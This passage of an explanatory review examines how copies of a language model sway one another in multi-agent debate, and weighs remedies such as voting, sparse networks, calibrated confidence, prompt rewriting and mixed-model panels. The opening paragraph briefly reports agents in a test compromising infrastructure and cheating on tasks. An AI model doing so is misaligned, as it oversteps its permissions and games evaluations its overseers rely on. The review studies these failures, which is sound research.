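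OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. This makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to a fixed trait of the model, though the comparison doesn't isolate peer influence. A controlled test would give agents the same tasks and budgets in a secure simulation, some with no board, some with a board written by copies, and some with the same messages credited to a different model. If the agents without a board were just as willing to cheat but achieved less, the board would mainly have pooled the agents' abilities.

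### A research team made of copies

Wijk and colleagues also used a team of copies, giving most of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents because they had too much material to read themselves. These agents often managed large trees of sub-agents and wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors and poor judgment calls that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted without question the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

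This resembles conformity, but the analysts weren't members of the group they were describing, and no majority was pressing them to agree. Reading the text seems to have been enough to shift their judgment. About 5% of the agents under study were, like the analysts, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so some analysts were reviewing their own model's reasoning. The researchers don't report whether those analysts were more lenient. Wijk and colleagues worry that the summaries may be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how well they coordinated, which is a reason to be cautious about the more dramatic stories of a united swarm.

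## What reduces wrong agreement, and what does it cost?

Keeping copies from communicating is the surest way to stop them from talking one another out of a right answer, but it also stops them from correcting one another's mistakes. A fair test of a remedy therefore counts the right answers it keeps copies from abandoning and subtracts the corrections it prevents.

### Collapses prevented, corrections lost

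Li and colleagues applied a rule for stopping debates early to their saved debates. Wherever the rule would have stopped a debate, they replaced the final majority with the first one. In those debates, this prevented every collapse but also lost every correction.

| Rule | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first majority | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | −8.5 points |
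| Keep it if the model changes its answers readily | 6,525 | 97 | 280 | −2.8 points |
| Keep every first majority | 1,255 (separate set) | 129 | 97 | +2.5 points |
| Keep it if the majority changes in round one | 1,255 (separate set) | 74 | 56 | +1.4 points |

The 6,525 debates come from the four small open models in the main count. Li and colleagues also had a program choose a stopping rule using three of these models, then tested it on the fourth. No rule that stopped any debates produced a gain on the first three models, so the program chose one that never stopped a debate. Knowing which models readily change their answers didn't help decide when to stop their debates.

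The gains in the separate set are weak evidence for early stopping. All 129 collapses in that set came from the four newer Qwen models whose high collapse rates were mostly an artefact of unfinished replies. In the other 456 debates, the round-one rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections. The rule's overall gain of 1.4 points is also small enough to be due to chance.

A developer might consider it worse to lose a right answer than to miss a correction. If each prevented collapse counts w times as much as a lost correction, a rule breaks even when w equals corrections lost divided by collapses prevented. Keeping every first majority in the main set breaks even at w = 804/251, or 3.2, so it does net harm at w = 2 and net good at w = 4. The break-even weight is 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 for Phi-4-mini and 9.2 for Qwen3-4B.

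A large weight on collapses is hard to justify on a quiz, because the user gets a wrong answer either way. It makes more sense if people trust an answer more after a panel has discussed it, or if collapses tend to happen where mistakes do a lot of harm. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the weight before choosing a rule, since a high enough weight would make almost any rule that prevents collapses look good.

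### Voting without discussion

Always keeping the first majority answer is the same as taking a vote among copies that never talk. Voting did worse than debate in Li and colleagues' main set, but it used three replies per question, compared with twelve for debate.

Voting does better than debate when both use similar numbers of replies. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each panel was made up of copies of one model and used about six replies per question. Each method clearly beat a single copy reasoning step by step in at most 20% of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark.

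A vote over several step-by-step answers did better still. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat the standard debate procedure of Du and colleagues by 0.7 to 7.4 points on six of the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, and lost by 1.4 points on competition mathematics. Part of that lead comes from the prompts, because the standard debate prompt didn't include a request for step-by-step reasoning, and adding one improved the debates.

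*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with debate among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, asking for reasoning in both conditions. A vote on the copies' first answers was more accurate than five rounds of debate in nine of twelve pairings of model and benchmark, although the debate used five times as many replies.

They build on a 2025 proof by Choi and colleagues that helps to explain this. Suppose each copy keeps a tally of answers and adds one mark for every answer it reads. If a copy has three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, it answers correctly 60% of the time, and so do the other copies. If it then reads five of their answers, three will be right on average, so its tally will average six to four and its average chance of answering correctly will still be 60%.

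Discussion can still make the vote less accurate. In the earlier example of three copies with independent errors, the vote was right 78% of the time when each copy was right 70% of the time, and 35% when each was right 40%. If the copies talk until they all agree and their average chance of being right stays the same, the panel's accuracy falls to 70% in the first case and rises to 40% in the second. This fits Zhu and colleagues' observation that debate tended to help more on datasets the model found harder. However, the proof assumes that copies only count answers, and a copy that recognises a sound argument can do better.

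Private revision also avoids peer influence. It did better than debate in Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels of ten but slightly worse in Li and colleagues' panels of three.

### Debating only when the first answers differ

Copies have little to debate when they all give the same first answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with five copies of GPT-4o, the copies would have skipped 79% of their discussions if they had debated only when their first answers differed. They would also have missed any chance to correct a mistake that all five shared, though such corrections are rare.

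This saves a lot of money but does little to prevent collapses, because most collapses and corrections happen in the debates that remain.

*CONCAT* goes further by limiting discussion to one copy for each distinct answer. Ma and colleagues group copies by answer, choose the most confident copy in each group as its leader, and let only the leaders exchange responses. They also cut the links between leaders that they predict are least likely to help, based on the leaders' confidence and whether they disagree. A final call to the model takes every copy's answer as input and produces the panel's answer.

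The pruning halved waiting time compared with ordinary debate for Qwen2.5-14B and cut it by 55.5% for Llama-3-8B. Judging by the published ratios of accuracy to waiting time, accuracy stayed within about 1% of ordinary debate's. Ma and colleagues justify the pruning by noting that over 83% of the exchanges they examined corrected no errors. That figure overstates the share of wasted exchanges because it includes those in which the reader was already right.

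Showing each answer once has another advantage when the debaters are copies of one model. If four copies say B and one says A, the lone copy in an ordinary debate sees four votes that may reflect a single shared mistake, whereas with *CONCAT* it sees one argument for B. But the number of votes is sometimes useful, because the model's usual answer is often right. Ma and colleagues report accuracy and speed but not collapses and corrections, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

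### Limiting who sees whom

A developer can also slow the spread of mistakes by letting each agent see only some of its peers' judgments. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* with groups of seven agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false in the first half of 2025. They exchanged judgments until they all agreed, for at most ten rounds.

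| Peers each agent reads | Accuracy, plain exchange | Rounds to agree | Accuracy, own view weighted | Rounds to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 6.9 | 79% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 73% | 6.2 | 82% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 74% | 5.7 | 83% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 75% | 5.2 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 76% | 5.0 | 85% | 3.4 |

With GPT-4o, groups were five points less accurate when agents read two peers instead of six in a plain exchange, and the gap was the same for the other two models. Reading fewer peers didn't save tokens with GPT-4o either, because the groups needed more rounds to agree. Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors stayed below nine points, so a single five-point gap could be noise, but accuracy fell in all three models.

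They still warn that denser networks raise the risk of "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which the agents settle on a wrong verdict with high confidence. Limiting contact might therefore be worthwhile when a confident mistake does more harm than an unresolved disagreement.

The gain is larger in the weighted columns, where a formula decides whether an agent switches, based on every agent's stated confidence and a setting α for the weight on its own view. At α = 0.75, the best value in most settings, an agent's own answer counts as much as those of three equally confident peers. If all agents are equally confident, one that reads six peers switches only if at least five disagree with it. With six peers, the formula raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 85%, but it introduced confidence and self-reliance together, so the gain could come from either.

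It is also unclear how independent the agents became. At α = 1 the formula gives peers no weight, yet GPT-4o groups whose agents read six peers still agreed after about three rounds. The peers' text probably still influenced the agents' new judgments.

Han and colleagues also tested a star network, in which six agents report to a central agent that decides in a single round. With the weighting, GPT-4o agents scored 82% in this arrangement. A star network is quick, but its answer depends on how good the central agent is.

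### Assigned dissenters

One truthful partner removed most of the errors in Asch's experiment, which suggests telling one copy to disagree. Multi-Persona, one of the five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, does something close to this. An "angel" argues for an answer, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge decides.

It was the only one of the five that never clearly beat a single copy reasoning step by step. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.1% on CommonsenseQA, where the single copy scored 82.9%, and 51.9% on competition mathematics, where the single copy scored 72.9%. It corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong.

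The likely reason is that when a model is right 83% of the time, an opponent that always objects is usually attacking a right answer. The judge learns nothing from the objection, because the opponent would have objected whether or not the answer was right. Asch's partner helped because he told the truth. But even a truthful ally did little for small models facing six wrong peers, and personas that encouraged disagreement hardly changed the accuracy of two copies.

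Real disagreement is a better source of dissent. Zhu and colleagues had each model write ten initial answers, then started the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If eight answers are A, one is B and one is C, the debate starts with three copies of A, one B and one C. The dissenting answers come from the model itself, and each has a real chance of being right.

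This method beat ordinary debate in 11 of 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and beat a vote of five copies in eight of them. But it lost to the vote on MMLU, by 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the example above, the selection cuts A's share from 80% to 60%, which discards good evidence whenever the model's usual answer is right. The method also requires five extra answers, and Zhu and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote of all ten answers.

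### Making confidence mean something

If copies were more confident when they were right, peers could give a correct minority answer more weight than an unsure majority. In the tally model, suppose right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, and copies weight each answer by its confidence. A copy that starts with three marks for the right answer and two for the wrong one, then reads three right answers and two wrong ones, ends with 5.4 marks to 2.8. Its chance of being right rises from 60% to 66%, whereas counting all answers equally would have left it at 60%.

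Language models tend to state high confidence even when they are wrong, so asking them how confident they are isn't enough. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had copies show one another their confidence, they did no better than copies revising privately. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the two models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to use their peers' scores when revising.

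Five trained copies debating each other beat a vote of five untrained copies in 11 of 12 pairings, by 1.9 points on average. The largest gains came on GPQA and on a set of school science questions, neither of which was in the training data. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only right answers, and not honest confidence, the copies usually scored lower, which suggests that the confidence itself helped.

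However, there is no comparison with a vote of five trained copies. The training also rewarded right answers, so the copies may have become better at answering alone. The method does not help when all the copies are confident of the same mistake.

### Rewriting the question

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) describes a system that rewrites the prompt during a debate when most agents stop changing their answers without agreeing, when agents swap answers, or when an agent adopts a peer's answer with a very similar explanation. A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for this task, rewrites the prompt using the discussion so far.

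Pitre and colleagues report that their remedy was more accurate than single agents and ordinary debate on six datasets. Before applying it, they studied debates between pairs of related but not identical models, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, or the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The warning sign for copied explanations could also give false alarms among true copies, which tend to write similar explanations even when they haven't read each other's.

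The gain probably doesn't come from less deference. Pitre and colleagues reviewed wrong answers and failures to agree by hand, and traced half to misread prompts and 40% to ambiguous instructions. Their single-agent score on GSM8K was only 50%, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored 91% in Zhang and colleagues' tests without being asked to reason step by step. With a starting score that low, a clearer prompt could help a lot.

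Rewriting prompts can also give away the answer. In the paper's example, the question is whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine, and the expected answer is no. The rewritten prompt tells agents to consider the damage to the machine, responsibility for shared appliances and whether the act showed negligence. The rewriting model isn't given the answers to test questions, but it learned from successful rewrites of similar questions, so it may in effect be adding its own opinion to the panel.

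Training the method requires questions with known answers from each dataset, and each rewrite adds computation to a debate that already took about three times as much as one agent. Yao and colleagues object that the method treats yielding purely as a fault, although agents must also yield to adopt a peer's right answer.

Some of the same researchers have since become more critical of this approach. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) list *CONSENSAGENT* among methods that optimise for agreement, and warn that optimising for agreement makes matters worse if the agreement came from sycophancy. They propose measuring how agents reach agreement, for example whether one agent dominates or the group converges in a single round. These measures need no answer key, so they are useful for open-ended work that quizzes don't cover.

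### Training against collapse

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, trained agents with rewards for keeping their answers from round to round, agreeing with one another early, reaching a clear final vote, and being right. They ran five agents for five rounds on open models such as Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. They report that the trained agents recovered from collapse with accuracy more than 25% higher than other training methods achieved. But they call any debate that ends in a wrong answer a collapse, so the figure doesn't show how many correct majorities the method preserved or how many corrections it prevented.

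Rewarding agreement is risky. In the GSM8K tests, uncertainty about the final vote averaged 0.67 in failed debates and 0.09 in successful ones, so failures usually involved visible disagreement. But groupthink ends in firm agreement, which a measure of disagreement won't detect.

If being right has too little weight, the rewards could favor agents that stay wrong over agents that correct themselves. Suppose the rewards for stability, agreement and a clear vote each have a weight of 1, and the reward for being right has a weight of λ. Five agents that give the same wrong answer throughout earn 3. Five agents that start with three wrong and two right, then all settle on the right answer in the first round, earn 0.85 for stability, 0.9 for agreement and 1 for a clear vote, plus λ. Correcting the mistake therefore earns a higher reward only if λ is above 0.25. Tang and colleagues set the weights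 separately for each agent and push less stable agents harder toward stability, so the balance matters most for agents that waver.

Training also requires questions with known answers and access to the model's weights. Because the method trains each agent to a different degree, five copies would no longer be identical afterwards.

Removing the training that makes models agreeable probably wouldn't be enough. In *Not Just RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models from four families, which haven't had that training, also replaced right answers with wrong ones. Later training partly reduced the problem. Altering the model's internal activity restored most of the lost right answers, but that technique normally needs a recording of the model processing the question undisturbed. A developer who has that recording could use the answer the model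 gave then.

### Panels of different models

Different models should make different mistakes, so a majority among them should be better evidence than a majority of copies. Zhang and colleagues tested this by drawing each reply at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. They report that the mixed panels gained 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two panels of copies. If one model is better, a mixed panel can beat that average because it contains the better model, so the table compares the mixed panel with the better of the two panels of copies instead.

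| Debate method | Copies of GPT-4o-mini | Copies of Llama 3.1 70B | Mixed panel | Mixed minus better copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | −1.7 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent over nine benchmarks. With standard debate, the mixed panel beat both panels of copies on four benchmarks, most clearly on programming tasks and exam questions. On the other five, copies of the better model matched or beat it. A developer who knew which model was better on each benchmark and used only copies of that one would have averaged 75.8%, about one percentage point below the mixed panel. So mixing models seems to help, but much less than the reported gains suggest.

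The gain came mainly from questions that only one of the two models could solve. The mixed panel also removes the need to know in advance which model can solve a given question, which may be its main practical benefit. However, it requires running a second model, and there is a risk that the weaker model persuades the stronger one of a wrong answer.

A weaker model can still help if its errors are different enough. If three models are right 70%, 70% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for three copies of a 70% model that always err together. The advantage disappears if the third model is right only 50% of the time. In practice errors overlap, and a weak model can make the others less accurate through discussion, as one Mistral model did to two Llama models in Wynn and colleagues' tests.

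Discussion may not be the best way to use the difference between models. On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, the mixed panel in standard debate averaged 80.0%, while a plain vote over step-by-step answers from GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 80.4%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a plain vote over answers from both models, which would benefit from the models' different mistakes without letting either model persuade the other to abandon a right answer.
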